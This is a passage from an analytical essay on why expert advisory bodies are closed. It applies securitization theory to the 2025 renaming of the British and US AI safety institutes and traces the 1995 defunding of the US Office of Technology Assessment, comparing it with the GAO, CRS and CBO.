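The reasons politicians give for closing an expert body are weak evidence of their motives, because they will give whichever reason sounds best. The timing of their complaints is better evidence. If they objected to particular studies for years while the majority supported the body, and acted only after an election, both explanations are partly right. If they objected to the studies only after deciding to close the body, breadth looks more like an excuse.

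| Question | If breadth invites attack | If lost support ends bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Which broad bodies should survive? | Those that avoid divisive subjects or report in private | Those that many legislators in both parties use, whatever they study |
| Is a narrowed body safe after a change of government? | Mostly, if it keeps off divisive subjects | Only if the new government also values it |
| What should attackers name? | Particular studies and subjects, even before control changes | The body's sponsors, cost and duplication, with complaints about subjects added late |

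## Securitization theory and the case against the security framing

Expert bodies need political support, and framing their work as a matter of security is one way to win it. Critics object that this support has drawbacks, and the most developed version of their argument draws on securitization theory, which scholars in Copenhagen began to work out in the late 1980s.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

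Traditional security studies focused on which threats a state faced and what force it needed to meet them. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde instead studied how people come to treat something as a threat. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), they kept the old idea that security is about survival. But according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they thought a claim about survival could arise in any of five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal or political.

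Suppose a president says that a foreign-owned telephone company could cut the country's communications in a war. The president is the securitizing actor, the person who presents something as a threat. The country is the referent object, the thing whose survival is said to be at stake, and the legislature is the audience. The president's claim alone is only a securitizing move. If the legislature accepts it and lets the government seize the company without the usual court hearing, the president has securitized the issue, and the seizure is an exceptional measure. If the legislature rejects the claim, the company remains a matter for ordinary politics.

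The president's claim is a speech act, a term from the philosophy of language for speech that performs an action, such as making a promise or naming a ship. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition in which Buzan and Wæver call securitization a successful speech act through which a community comes to agree that something is an existential threat, which makes possible a call for "urgent and exceptional measures".

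As E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* points out, the idea of a referent object also lets people ask whose security a policy protects, since even a "global" threat such as terrorism does not worry everyone equally.

### Why Wæver wanted less security

Three years before the book, Wæver (1995) put the idea more bluntly in *Securitization and Desecuritization*: "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". He accepted that some threats are real, and that a government needs the strength to stop a foreign army that crosses its border. But officials who call something a security problem claim a special right to deal with it by any means, and they judge how far that right goes. They can use it to protect the country or their own position.

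Wæver's main example was Cold War Europe. Communist governments in the East feared unrest at home, so they treated almost all contact with Western society as a danger to the state. Western governments were more secure at home and used the word "security" mainly for military matters. West German politicians such as Willy Brandt tried to reassure the eastern governments, so that they would have fewer excuses for repression and people could debate more questions openly. Wæver's slogan for this was "less security, more politics!" He called the return of an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary debate "desecuritization". The eastern governments fell in 1989 when, on his account, their own elites no longer believed in the call to restore order.

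In the East, the label "security" was broad enough to cover the economy and any outside influence on domestic affairs, so a security remit is narrow only where a government chooses to keep it narrow.

Around 1990, activists, diplomats and some defence experts began calling environmental damage a security threat. Wæver advised against it, and the warnings he gathered from other scholars apply fairly directly to AI. Buzan had pointed out that environmental damage is mostly unintended, while security policy developed to deal with opponents who act deliberately. Hiring software that rejects older applicants has no opponent behind it either. Richard Moss warned that the word "security" invites a centralised response from powerful state organisations, which suits few environmental problems. Much of the harm from AI will likewise appear in hospitals, schools and workplaces, which existing inspectors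 know better than intelligence agencies do.

Daniel Deudney worried that a security framing encourages people to think in terms of us and them, which can distract them from their own country's part in the problem. A government that sees AI mainly as a contest with foreign rivals may look less hard at its own companies. Another objection was political: security is defensive and protects existing arrangements whether or not they deserve it. If AI firms gained too much power, a body whose job was to defend the country against attackers would have little reason to study them.

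Buzan still acknowledged that national security "has an enormous power as an instrument of social and political mobilization" and expected environmentalists to keep using the security label. But he preferred to make producers, consumers and tax officials count environmental costs in their ordinary decisions. Liability rules and competition law would be rough equivalents for AI. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* argues that the label hurt climate policy by turning it into a matter for states pursuing their national interests. That is hard to prove, since governments might have put their national interests first anyway.

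### Audience, context and routine

*‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), a review of the research, quotes the 1998 book's rule that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". But the book gives little help in identifying the audience and doesn't specify what counts as acceptance. There may also be several audiences who disagree. Some researchers have treated a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change gradually.

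Thierry Balzacq, one of the review's three authors, gave the audience and the context more weight in his own work. He describes securitization as a gradual effort in which an actor uses metaphors, stereotypes, emotions and policy tools to persuade an audience to see a danger in a certain way. The effort has to result in a policy made for that danger, but the policy need not break any normal rule. The most important audience is the "enabling audience", which can authorise the actor to proceed.

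A study by Paul Roe shows that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win the moral support of the British public but won the formal support of Parliament, which was enough to go to war.

Context includes both the immediate occasion, such as a summit or an interview, and the wider institutions and culture around it. In Balzacq's view, context can strengthen or weaken a speaker, so the same sentence may persuade at a military conference and sound absurd at a trade fair. The 1998 book treats context as a helpful condition but also holds that the word "security" has a logic of its own wherever anyone uses it. Critics find those positions hard to reconcile.

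Another group of scholars pays less attention to speeches and more to routine work. Didier Bigo studied police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, and argued that they had brought migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking under one security approach, at the expense of other ways of seeing them, such as in terms of social inequality. Tugba Basaran found that governments had created special waiting zones in airports through ordinary laws. If she is right, an issue can be securitized without emergency powers. This wider definition makes it difficult to name an area of government that it would exclude. The review also notes that most research has looked at successful cases, so it offers less evidence on how often securitizing moves fail.

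### Threats and risks

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, proposed a separate category for dangers that governments try to manage over a long time. In his terms, a threat directly causes harm, while a risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, quote his summary that securitization leads to a plan to defend something against a threat, and riskification to "a plan of action to govern the conditions of possibility for harm".

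If criminals use an AI model to attack hospital computers, for example, a government that reasons about threats will look for the criminals and try to keep them away from the model. A government that reasons about risks will ask why one attack can do so much damage. It may find that hospitals run old software and that most depend on the same few suppliers, and it will then start repairs that take years.

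Much technology assessment is closer to riskification than to securitization, because it studies how harm could arise before anyone has caused it. Corry's conditions of possibility for harm also resemble structural risk. In his terms, a government that narrows a body's remit from the effects of AI to attacks that use AI moves the body from risk reasoning to threat reasoning.

Corry did not regard riskification as harmless. Some of the writers he was answering feared that talk of risk would let governments make exceptional measures permanent in response to hypothetical dangers. The border between riskification and securitization is also unclear in practice. Morsut and Engen classify the COVID-19 lockdowns and mask rules as riskification because the authorities explained them openly and the public saw them as legitimate. But lockdowns were urgent and suspended ordinary freedoms, which is what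 the 1998 book meant by exceptional measures.

### The two renamings, concept by concept

The possible securitizing actors are Peter Kyle and Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Kyle renamed the British institute while in Munich in February 2025, and Lutnick announced the American institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in a statement that June. Both could speak for their governments on AI, though neither ran a defence or intelligence department.

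Kyle said the change would protect "our citizens – and those of our allies" from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values and way of life", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The referent object in this statement was Britain and its allies, and the threat was human attackers, although his later letter also mentioned danger from the models themselves. In 2023 ministers had talked of humanity losing control of AI. Judged by its language, the founding of the institute was closer to a securitizing move than the renaming.

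Lutnick's wording is harder to classify. He accused earlier officials of using censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but then promised that the new center would hold commercial AI to national security standards. His treatment of American companies looks a little like desecuritization, except that Wæver wanted issues to return to public debate, while Lutnick wanted fewer limits on innovators. His treatment of foreign AI, which the center would check for hidden malicious behaviour, looks more like securitization.

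Renaming an institute is a speech act, because the name changes when a minister with the authority to change it says so. Securitization also requires the claim that a danger is too urgent for the normal rules. Kyle came close to denying that claim when he insisted that the institute's work "won't change".

The ministers, officers and security experts at Munich were an elite audience who would probably like the new name, but they had no power over the institute. Parliament had some power over it, but Kyle informed Parliament in a written statement, on which members do not vote. Lutnick's department had set up the American institute itself and could rename it without a vote in Congress. No enabling audience in either country had to accept or reject the new names, so researchers have little acceptance to measure.

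The context helped Kyle more than any argument he made. Security is the usual subject at Munich, and that same week Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The British government complained that the text did not address "harder questions" about national security.

Each renaming changed a label and a set of priorities, but neither was securitization in the strict 1998 sense. Neither minister asked for exceptional measures, companies kept voluntarily submitting their models for testing, and no ordinary law was set aside.

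Governments have securitized other parts of AI policy. *High vs. Low AGI*, a 2025 paper on AI and geopolitics, points to American export controls on semiconductors, restrictions on Chinese investment in AI and limits on visas for Chinese researchers. In each case, officials invoked competition with China, and the people they needed to persuade tolerated departures from normal trade and academic exchange. The paper also suggests that AI work is harder to securitize while researchers publish it openly, and that security agencies have an advantage in disputes over securitization because they can classify information.

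Scholars who study securitization through routine practices would be slower to conclude that the institutes have not been securitized. The British institute announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, and a new team on criminal misuse. If defence and police officials come to choose the questions an institute studies, its work will have entered the security field without any emergency. An institute's staffing, clients and published reports are better evidence of this than its name.

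*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that officials describe the dangers in similar terms but govern them differently. It argues that securitization theory explains why AI reached the security agenda but not what each government then does about it. Chinese officials treat threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and respond with comprehensive regulation led by the state. The security approach there is broad, as it was in communist Eastern Europe. British ministers chose to drop bias and free speech from the British institute's work, and the word "security" did not require them to.

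### What the critics objected to

The British critics of 2025 seldom used the vocabulary of securitization theory, and their complaints differed. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, told The Independent that the narrower approach risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. He cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact feared that the government would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms.

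Kyle partly answered Birtwistle by writing that other programmes in his department dealt with bias, but neither of the two he named is a public body that tests the most advanced models and reports its findings.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, had almost the opposite worry. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed signs that the British institute might examine military uses of AI, but feared that it would do so superficially and give unready systems a "clean chit". She said that attackers can exploit weaknesses in advanced models and may be able to extract the sensitive data used to train them. She wanted independent evaluation, "insulated from industry partnerships". Khlaaf accepted national security as the goal but doubted that the institute would protect it.

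In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) also argues from inside the security framing. He criticizes what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. This belief assumes that a lead in AI will last, that rules slow companies down, and that speed makes a country safer. He disputes the first assumption, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A country that removes safeguards to gain a lead may lose that lead within a year and still lack the safeguards.

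Abiri's evidence against the second assumption is weaker, since it relies partly on companies' reports about themselves and on studies of environmental rules. Against the third, he argues that deregulation spreads the dangers security officials fear, such as cyber-attacks now and easier access to biological weapons later. But Abiri is writing about regulation, and neither renamed institute regulates anyone. His argument applies to them mainly because it challenges the view, expressed by Lutnick, that earlier safeguards had held innovators back.

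Abiri's account also complicates the Copenhagen theory. Wæver expected officials to use security to gain powers for the state, but in Abiri's examples politicians and companies use it to free companies from government rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on regulation of AI by U.S. states, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. This securitizing move won over the House but failed with another audience, and the ban did not become law. It still came much closer to an exceptional measure than either renaming did.

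In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) ask who decides how much danger is acceptable. They discuss Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit on risk of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He also thought that experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let society decide, through its political institutions, which ones to accept.

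Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies, and organisations devoted to "AI safety", have taken over both jobs. These groups justify their own thresholds by citing an arms race with China and speculating about human extinction. They also use established engineering terms loosely, such as "safety case", which means a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". They expect it to put weaker systems into military use, which adversaries could exploit, and to lower civilian standards, because these often follow military precedent.

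Their comparison with the Cold War is a good one, because Americans set public limits on nuclear risk despite the arms race. Their doubts about how well AI performs are less convincing now, since models have improved a great deal since they wrote. Their criticism applies as much to the safety movement as to the security establishment, because people who warn of extinction are also making a securitizing move. Restoring the word "safety" to an institute's name would not change who sets its thresholds.

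### Where the security label fits

Some dangers from AI are security threats by any definition. An extremist group that wants help with a pathogen has a purpose and a victim in mind, and states have long dealt with such groups. The warnings against treating environmental problems as security threats apply only weakly to such cases.

Security testers also need a different method from people who study accidents, as Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. A fault in a model's safeguards that appears by accident once in a million uses may be tolerable for ordinary users. But an attacker who learns what triggers the fault can produce it every time, so the average rate does not measure the danger from attackers. Testers have to look for the worst case, which requires people who are used to thinking like attackers. A security institute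 can reasonably claim to be the right place for them to work.

But Qi and colleagues wanted governments to work on both safety and security, and they noticed that one is easily neglected. A safety research programme at the US National Science Foundation excluded work on defending AI systems against adversaries, which a military research agency paid for separately. In 2024 they feared that lawmakers who heard the word "safety" would forget about security. The British change of 2025 creates the opposite danger, that safety will be forgotten. The two also depend on each other, because an attacker who breaks a system's defences can cause the kind of harm that safety work is meant to prevent.

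Defenders of the security label add that it brings money, access and attention. The claim about money is doubtful so far. The British government committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the institute, before the remit narrowed, and the American institute leaned towards security early on without gaining stable funding. The argument about access is stronger, because agencies that hold secret knowledge about weapons are more likely to share it with a body they regard as part of the security community.

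Wæver noticed a drawback to attention from security officials in the environmental debate. During the 1980s, security establishments had distrusted talk of non-military threats because it implied that the armed forces received too much money. After 1989, with the Cold War over, they took up the environment, migration and drugs. Wæver thought they did so partly to stay relevant and keep their analysts employed.

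## How the Office of Technology Assessment lost its funding in 1995

The closure of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is a good test of competing explanations for why expert bodies are shut down. Congress gave the office a very broad remit, politicians complained about it for two decades, and public records show how they argued and voted at the end.

### An office under the control of committees

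In February 1972, the House of Representatives voted 256 to 118 for the bill that created the OTA. According to Kunkle, Democrats favoured it by 180 to 39, while Republicans split almost evenly, with 76 for and 79 against. One opponent, the Iowa Republican H. R. Gross, called it "one more boondoggling board" and asked why the General Accounting Office (the GAO's name until 2004) could not hire the few people needed. Members of Congress were still making that complaint in 1995.

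Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, won a lasting change to how the office was governed. The draft bill let the president appoint four members of its governing board, and Brooks feared that the president would in effect choose the director. The House instead gave every board seat to members of Congress. The final Act divided the twelve seats evenly between parties and chambers, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate every two years. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director sooner.

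Most members of Congress could not request a study, because the Act reserved that right for committee chairs, the board and the director. The office added its own safeguards, according to *Science and Congress*, a history of the office in *The New Atlantis*. Staff needed the agreement of the requesting committee's senior minority member, usually consulted other committees with a claim to the subject, and could not start until the board approved.

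Small teams of staff did most of the office's studies, which typically took 18 to 24 months and cost about half a million dollars each. A team gathered outside advisers who were likely to disagree with one another. For a 1993 study of what it costs to develop new medicines, the panel included economists, activists and drug company officials. Each final report set out several policies that Congress could adopt, without recommending any. When a committee asked about lie detectors in 1983, the staff reviewed the existing research instead of running experiments, and found no scientific support for using the machines to screen personnel for security. Congress relied heavily on that study in 1988, when it restricted employers' use of lie detectors.

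By 1995 the office had produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings, according to the Congressional Research Service. It released finished reports to Congress and the public at the same time, as The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* noted. In a single month it published reports on Russian nuclear proliferation, hip fractures in people over fifty, and virtual reality for combat training. Congress allowed it 143 permanent staff, and contractors and temporary experts brought the total to nearly 200. It cost about $22 million a year.

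### Kennedy, *Fat City* and missile defence

Some conservatives suspected the office of serving particular senators before it opened. In 1973 the magazine National Review worried that Edward Kennedy, the Massachusetts Democrat who had done most to secure the office's first funding, would turn it into a "political weapon". Kennedy chaired the office's board for the first two years, when several board members placed their own aides on the staff. The board also approved the office's first study, on generic drugs, for Kennedy's health subcommittee without waiting for the office's advisory council of outside experts to meet.

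Kennedy became chairman of the office's board again in 1977, and that May the director, Emilio Daddario, suddenly resigned. Newspapers reported that Kennedy had forced him out to make room for an aide, which both men denied. But a Republican left the board a week later, complaining of a "one-man operation", and a prominent Democrat on the board accused Kennedy of using the office for his own political purposes.

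The next director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, stopped board members from placing aides in the office, although one senator threatened to halve its budget. Peterson then asked more than 5,000 outsiders what the office should study. His list included population growth, with a discussion of contraception, which upset Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican on the board. Peterson left in early 1979, and Kunkle thinks the office was nearly abolished under him.

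This episode is the clearest support in the OTA's history for the view that a broad remit leaves an office open to attack, since one divisive subject turned a powerful senator against the director. Kunkle puts more weight on Peterson's wish for the office to choose its own subjects, which the members of Congress who oversaw it did not want.

Democrats complained too. In 1979 Jim Sasser of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on Congress's own budget, told a hearing that colleagues thought the office's studies were mediocre and often repeated other agencies' work. The journalist Donald Lambro wrote in *Fat City* (1980), a book about wasteful government spending, that many of the studies dealt with Kennedy's favourite subjects and always agreed with his views.

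John Gibbons, a physicist who directed the office from 1979 to 1993, rebuilt its reputation, partly by asking committees every year what they needed. His worst dispute concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In April 1984 the office published a background paper on the plan, written by a physicist under contract without the usual advisory panel. The physicist judged the chance of such a shield working as promised too remote to be a basis for policy. The Pentagon and the White House objected strongly, and the administration accused the office of exposing defence secrets. According to Kunkle, the accusation did not hold up.

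The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a critique that year. It praised the office's quality controls as comparable to those of the GAO and the Congressional Budget Office, but accused some of the staff of trying to discredit Reagan's programme. Gibbons had asked three reviewers about the paper, and they told him not to withdraw it, but Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence. The office published a fuller and more cautious study in 1985 and a third in 1988, which concluded that the shield would destroy at best "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. Democrats used that study to scale back the programme. Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, declared the same year that the office had lost any pretence of objectivity.

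A remit limited to national security would still have included missile defence. Yet the Pentagon was among the fiercest critics of the office's work on that subject, because the findings counted against a weapons programme it wanted.

The anger did the office little harm at first. Republicans controlled the Senate in 1984, yet Congress raised the office's staff limit from 139 to 143 for the fiscal year that began that October. The office's budget kept growing and, adjusted for inflation, peaked in 1992.

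### The votes of 1995

In 1993 a handful of conservative Republicans tried and failed to end funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). By then board members had warned its new director, Roger Herdman, that money would be tighter, and he cut the number of managers. In November 1994 Republicans won both chambers of Congress, taking the House for the first time in forty years. In their campaign document, the Contract with America, they had promised to cut Congress's own spending. Senate Republicans soon called for abolishing the OTA and suggested that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) could take over many of its duties.

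On 15 June 1995 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill to fund Congress's own operations in 1996. The bill gave the OTA no money, reduced committee staff by a third and cut other offices. In the floor debate on 21 June, Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the bill, argued that other agencies did the same work as the OTA (Congressional Record, 1995). Vic Fazio, a California Democrat who had held Packard's position until the 1994 election, proposed restoring $18.6 million for the OTA.

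Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who had once run the glassmaker Corning, offered a cheaper substitute that would have moved the office into the CRS with a budget of $15 million and cut about 50 of its 190 jobs. Houghton proposed to pay for this by taking $16.6 million from the rest of the Library of Congress, to which the CRS belongs, and this gave Packard a new argument. The Librarian of Congress telephoned Packard twice to ask for a no vote, and Packard told the House that the Library would lose 306 employees.

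The House chose Houghton's version over Fazio's by 228 votes to 201, but then voted 214 to 213 against adding it to the bill. Several Republicans, including Rick Lazio and Bill Paxon of New York, voted for Houghton's cheaper plan and then against adding it. Democrats were furious, because two of their members had been standing at the front of the chamber with their voting cards out when the chairman closed the vote. The American Institute of Physics report *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) says that Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader, insisted the vote had been proper but acknowledged that many members felt their victory "had been snatched from them", and that the leaders agreed to hold the vote again.

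Packard reminded members on 22 June that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed the amendment, but it passed by 220 to 204. The roll call in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows that 31 Republicans, including Lazio and Paxon, voted with 189 Democrats to keep the office. The votes against came from 198 Republicans, five Democrats and an independent.

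In the Senate, Connie Mack of Florida, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the bill, was already determined to abolish the OTA. In July the full Appropriations Committee approved a bill that ended the office and rejected the House's plan to move it into the CRS. On 20 July Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, proposed $15 million for the OTA and a plan to combine it with the GAO and the Government Printing Office by 2002. His co-sponsors included Kennedy and two Republicans, Ted Stevens of Alaska and Orrin Hatch, who had quarrelled with Peterson over contraception.

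The Senate voted 54 to 45 to set the amendment aside. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) warned supporters that the next stage would be hard. Members of both chambers would meet in a conference committee to reconcile their bills, and all but one of its likely Republican members seemed to oppose the office. Packard, who would help negotiate for the House, had already promised to "fight to shut it down in conference", although the House had voted to keep it.

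The conferees agreed on 27 July to end the office, Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. They accepted the view of Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, that the OTA was "a luxury", according to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), in COSSA's newsletter for social scientists. Their version of the bill included $6.1 million for an orderly shutdown. Members could then only accept or reject the whole bill, and very few would have rejected Congress's entire budget to save one small office.

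Most of the staff stayed to finish their work. The New York Times article *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) reported that they expected to publish 60 to 65 reports that year instead of the usual 50 or so. They had to abandon a study on protection against terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. The office closed on 29 September. The final spending law, the *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (Congress, 1995), dates from 19 November, seven weeks later.

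Congress closed the office just by removing its funding from an annual spending bill. The 1972 Act is still in force, so a later Congress could in principle reopen the office by restoring the funding.

### Duplication, delay and a wide remit

Packard, the only member who spoke against the office in the debate on the two amendments, argued mainly that the GAO and the CRS both had science staff and could do the same work. The Senate committee also supported ending the office's funding, but it refused to merge the OTA into the CRS because the two differed so much in purpose, methods and management that a merger would harm the CRS. If that was right, the CRS was not already doing the OTA's work. The New Atlantis also finds little overlap with any other agency. Critics had complained of duplication since 1972 while Congress kept funding the office, so the complaint can't explain why it lost its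 funding in 1995.

Critics had a better case when they complained that the office was slow. Robert Walker, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said that reports had come out after Congress had written the laws they might have influenced. Herdman admitted that this sometimes happened, but told Leary that researchers could give interim reports or testify while a study was under way. Julie Gorte, a former staff member, argued that the office mostly handled "termites in the basement" problems, which return to Congress year after year. The National Academy of Sciences, which Republicans named as a substitute, regularly took longer. Fazio invited the new majority to reform the office however it liked, but the conferees closed it. Delay probably did more damage indirectly, by giving busy members little reason to value the reports.

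There is little evidence that the office lost its funding because of its wide remit. Packard said that it had "increased its mission to other areas beyond science", which is close to Carpenter and Lewis's explanation. But its remit had always extended beyond science, and its first study was about medicines. Packard's most specific complaint was that the office had refused to study the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas on which, he said, the country had lost billions of dollars. On that point, he wanted the office to cover more. The supporters who spoke gave the range of its work as a reason to keep it, citing wiretapping, the space programme, Medicare and the clean-up of toxic waste.

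### Partisan memory and the members who used the office

Partisan perceptions of the OTA probably mattered more than the debate suggests. The New Atlantis reports that many leading Republicans thought the office too liberal to keep funding, although they rarely said so in public, and that some remembered Kennedy and the missile-defence studies. About 86 per cent of the Republicans who voted on 22 June voted to close it, but the result would have been much the same if they had only been following the Speaker on a budget bill. Republicans who knew the office well tended to defend it, including Houghton, Michael Oxley of Ohio, who sat on its board, and the conservative Henry Hyde of Illinois. Hatch, who had more reason than most to hold a grudge against the office, co-sponsored the Senate effort to save it.

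Few members of Congress had dealt with the office directly. According to Houghton's farewell in the Congressional Record (1995), 31 had ever served on its board, out of the many hundreds who sat in Congress while the office existed. Committee chairs could request studies, but House chairs had been Democrats for forty years, and they lost those positions in January 1995. The House did not formally appoint its half of the board that year, so senators alone oversaw the office in its last months.

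The roll call of 22 June fits this explanation well. Six of the new Republican committee chairs, who could now order studies themselves, voted to save the office: those for agriculture, banking, education, foreign affairs, government oversight and the judiciary. Of the 73 Republicans in their first term, only three voted to save it, compared with 28 of the other 158. First-term Republicans were also keener on cutting government, so unfamiliarity with the office can't account for the whole gap. Most of the 189 Democrats who supported the office had probably never requested a study from it either, which suggests that party loyalty influenced votes on both sides.

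Gibbons blamed the office's design for its shortage of defenders. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," he told Leary. The reports gave options without recommendations, so members on both sides of a debate could quote them and neither side owed a victory to the office.

### Bimber's argument and its critics

The political scientist Bruce Bimber gave the best-known explanation of the closure in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). He argued that the OTA had learned to be neutral because members of both parties controlled its money and agenda, so taking one side would have lost it the support of the other. The staff adapted to this after the trouble over Kennedy, and by 1995 the office was much less partisan than it had been in the 1970s. On this view, Republican leaders closed the OTA to show that they would cut Congress before asking others to accept cuts, not because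 it was biased. It was easy to cut because it was small and few members used it.

The budget figures support Bimber. The OTA cost about one per cent of Congress's budget, and the House bill was already $26 million below its spending limit, a margin larger than the office's entire budget. Houghton's plan to keep a smaller OTA inside another agency would have saved about $7 million. Hyde assured Republican leaders that it would "downsize to the bone", but they still opposed it. Leaders who only wanted savings could have accepted the plan. Packard told the House that the vote would test whether there was "a serious commitment to downsizing our own agencies", and abolishing the OTA was more convincing proof of that commitment than shrinking it would have been.

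Outside Congress, Greenberg (1995), writing for the Heritage Foundation in *Pay Freeze and Staff Cuts Needed to Perfect Reformist Legislative Appropriation Bill*, praised the bill for abolishing "unnecessary offices and functions". The foundation had accused the office of bias in 1984. Some Democrats also liked the idea of Congress cutting its own budget. The Indiana Democrat Lee Hamilton had voted for Houghton's amendment, but his newsletter *Congressional Reform* (Hamilton, 1995) listed the reduction of the OTA among the bill's "worthwhile reforms". The closure brought poor publicity. Bimber notes that news reports tended to portray it as either short-sighted or the end of a minor congressional perk, like free ice deliveries.

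The New Atlantis accepts much of this but doubts that the office was as neutral as its admirers believed. It argues that neutrality depends on who is judging, and that a report offering options can still favour one side through the options it includes. Richard Sclove, a critic from another direction, wrote for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, that the OTA sometimes gave the misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective. He argued that every study depends on value judgements about what to examine and how. Both points are compatible with Bimber's argument, which requires only that the staff tried to serve both parties, not that they succeeded in every report. His argument is weaker at explaining why Congress cut this office in particular. The wish for a visible cut could have been met by cutting another agency, and distrust left over from the missile-defence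 dispute may have made the OTA an easier choice.

The evidence is therefore strong that the need for a visible cut explains the timing and the refusal to compromise. It is fairly strong that the leaders could choose the OTA because few members depended on it. Partisan distrust also helped them, though how much has not been measured. Of the serious explanations, the breadth of the office's mandate has the weakest support. None of these factors made the outcome certain. If five more senators had supported Hollings on 20 July, both chambers would have gone into the conference with $15 million for the office, and conferees usually look for middle ground between the two bills.

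## Why the other congressional analysis offices survived

The bill that ended the OTA in 1995 also set the budgets of the three other offices that advise Congress, and members voted on all four under the same promise to spend less on Congress itself. The GAO and the CRS covered more subjects than the OTA, so they should have been in more danger if breadth had led Congress to close it. But Congress kept both, cutting the GAO's budget by a quarter and holding the CRS's almost level, and gave the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) slightly more money.

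This is about as close to a controlled comparison as one can get in politics, but it covers only four offices, which differed in size and age as well as remit.

### What Congress would lose without each office

The three survivors had quite different remits in the mid-1990s.

| Dimension | GAO | CBO | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Anything federal money pays for | The budget, the economy and the cost of bills | Anything before Congress |
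| Clients | Committees, members, and laws that order a study | Budget committees first, then other committees | Every committee and every member |
| Functions | Audits, evaluates, recommends, gives legal opinions on spending | Estimates and forecasts; makes no recommendations | Researches and explains; makes no recommendations |
| Audience | Mostly public | Public | Mostly congressional offices |

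Without the GAO, members of Congress would have to rely on government departments to report their own waste. In its *Fiscal Year 1996 Budget Estimates for the General Accounting Office* (1995), the office told Congress that it was well placed to spot rising costs in big programmes and warn of problems early. Gene Dodaro, then its head, wrote in June 2025 that laws and legislators' requests accounted for 95 per cent of its work, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

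The CBO supplies cost estimates that Congress needs to apply its own budget rules. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 requires the office to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and members can object on the floor to a bill that breaks the budget limits. Before 1974, Congress depended largely on the president's budget office for these estimates.

A newly elected member with a small staff can ask the CRS on any weekday how a farm subsidy works or what a court ruling means, and nobody else in Washington has a duty to answer. By contrast, many members could spend a whole career in Congress without needing an OTA study.

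### The cuts of 1995 to 1997

The budget figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for FY1998* (1997), and most of the staff figures come from Brookings' *Staffs of Congressional Support Agencies, FY1946* (2017). The 1995 staff figure for the GAO is the office's own count from that July.

| Office | Budget 1995 | Budget 1996 | Budget 1997 | Change | Staff 1995 | Staff 1997 |
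|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | $446.7m | $374.4m | $332.5m | −26% | about 4,350 | 3,341 |
| CRS | $60.1m | $60.1m | $62.6m | +4% | 746 | 726 |
| CBO | $23.0m | $24.3m | $24.5m | +7% | 214 | 232 |
| OTA | $21.3m | $6.1m (to close) | none | −100% | 143 | none |

Prices rose by about 6 per cent over the two years, so the CBO's purchasing power stayed roughly the same, while the CRS's fell by about 2 per cent and the GAO's by 30 per cent.

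The GAO lost by far the most money. Congress cut its budget by $114 million a year, more than five times the OTA's entire budget. Closing the OTA saved little by comparison, which fits Bimber's view that Republican leaders closed it for show.

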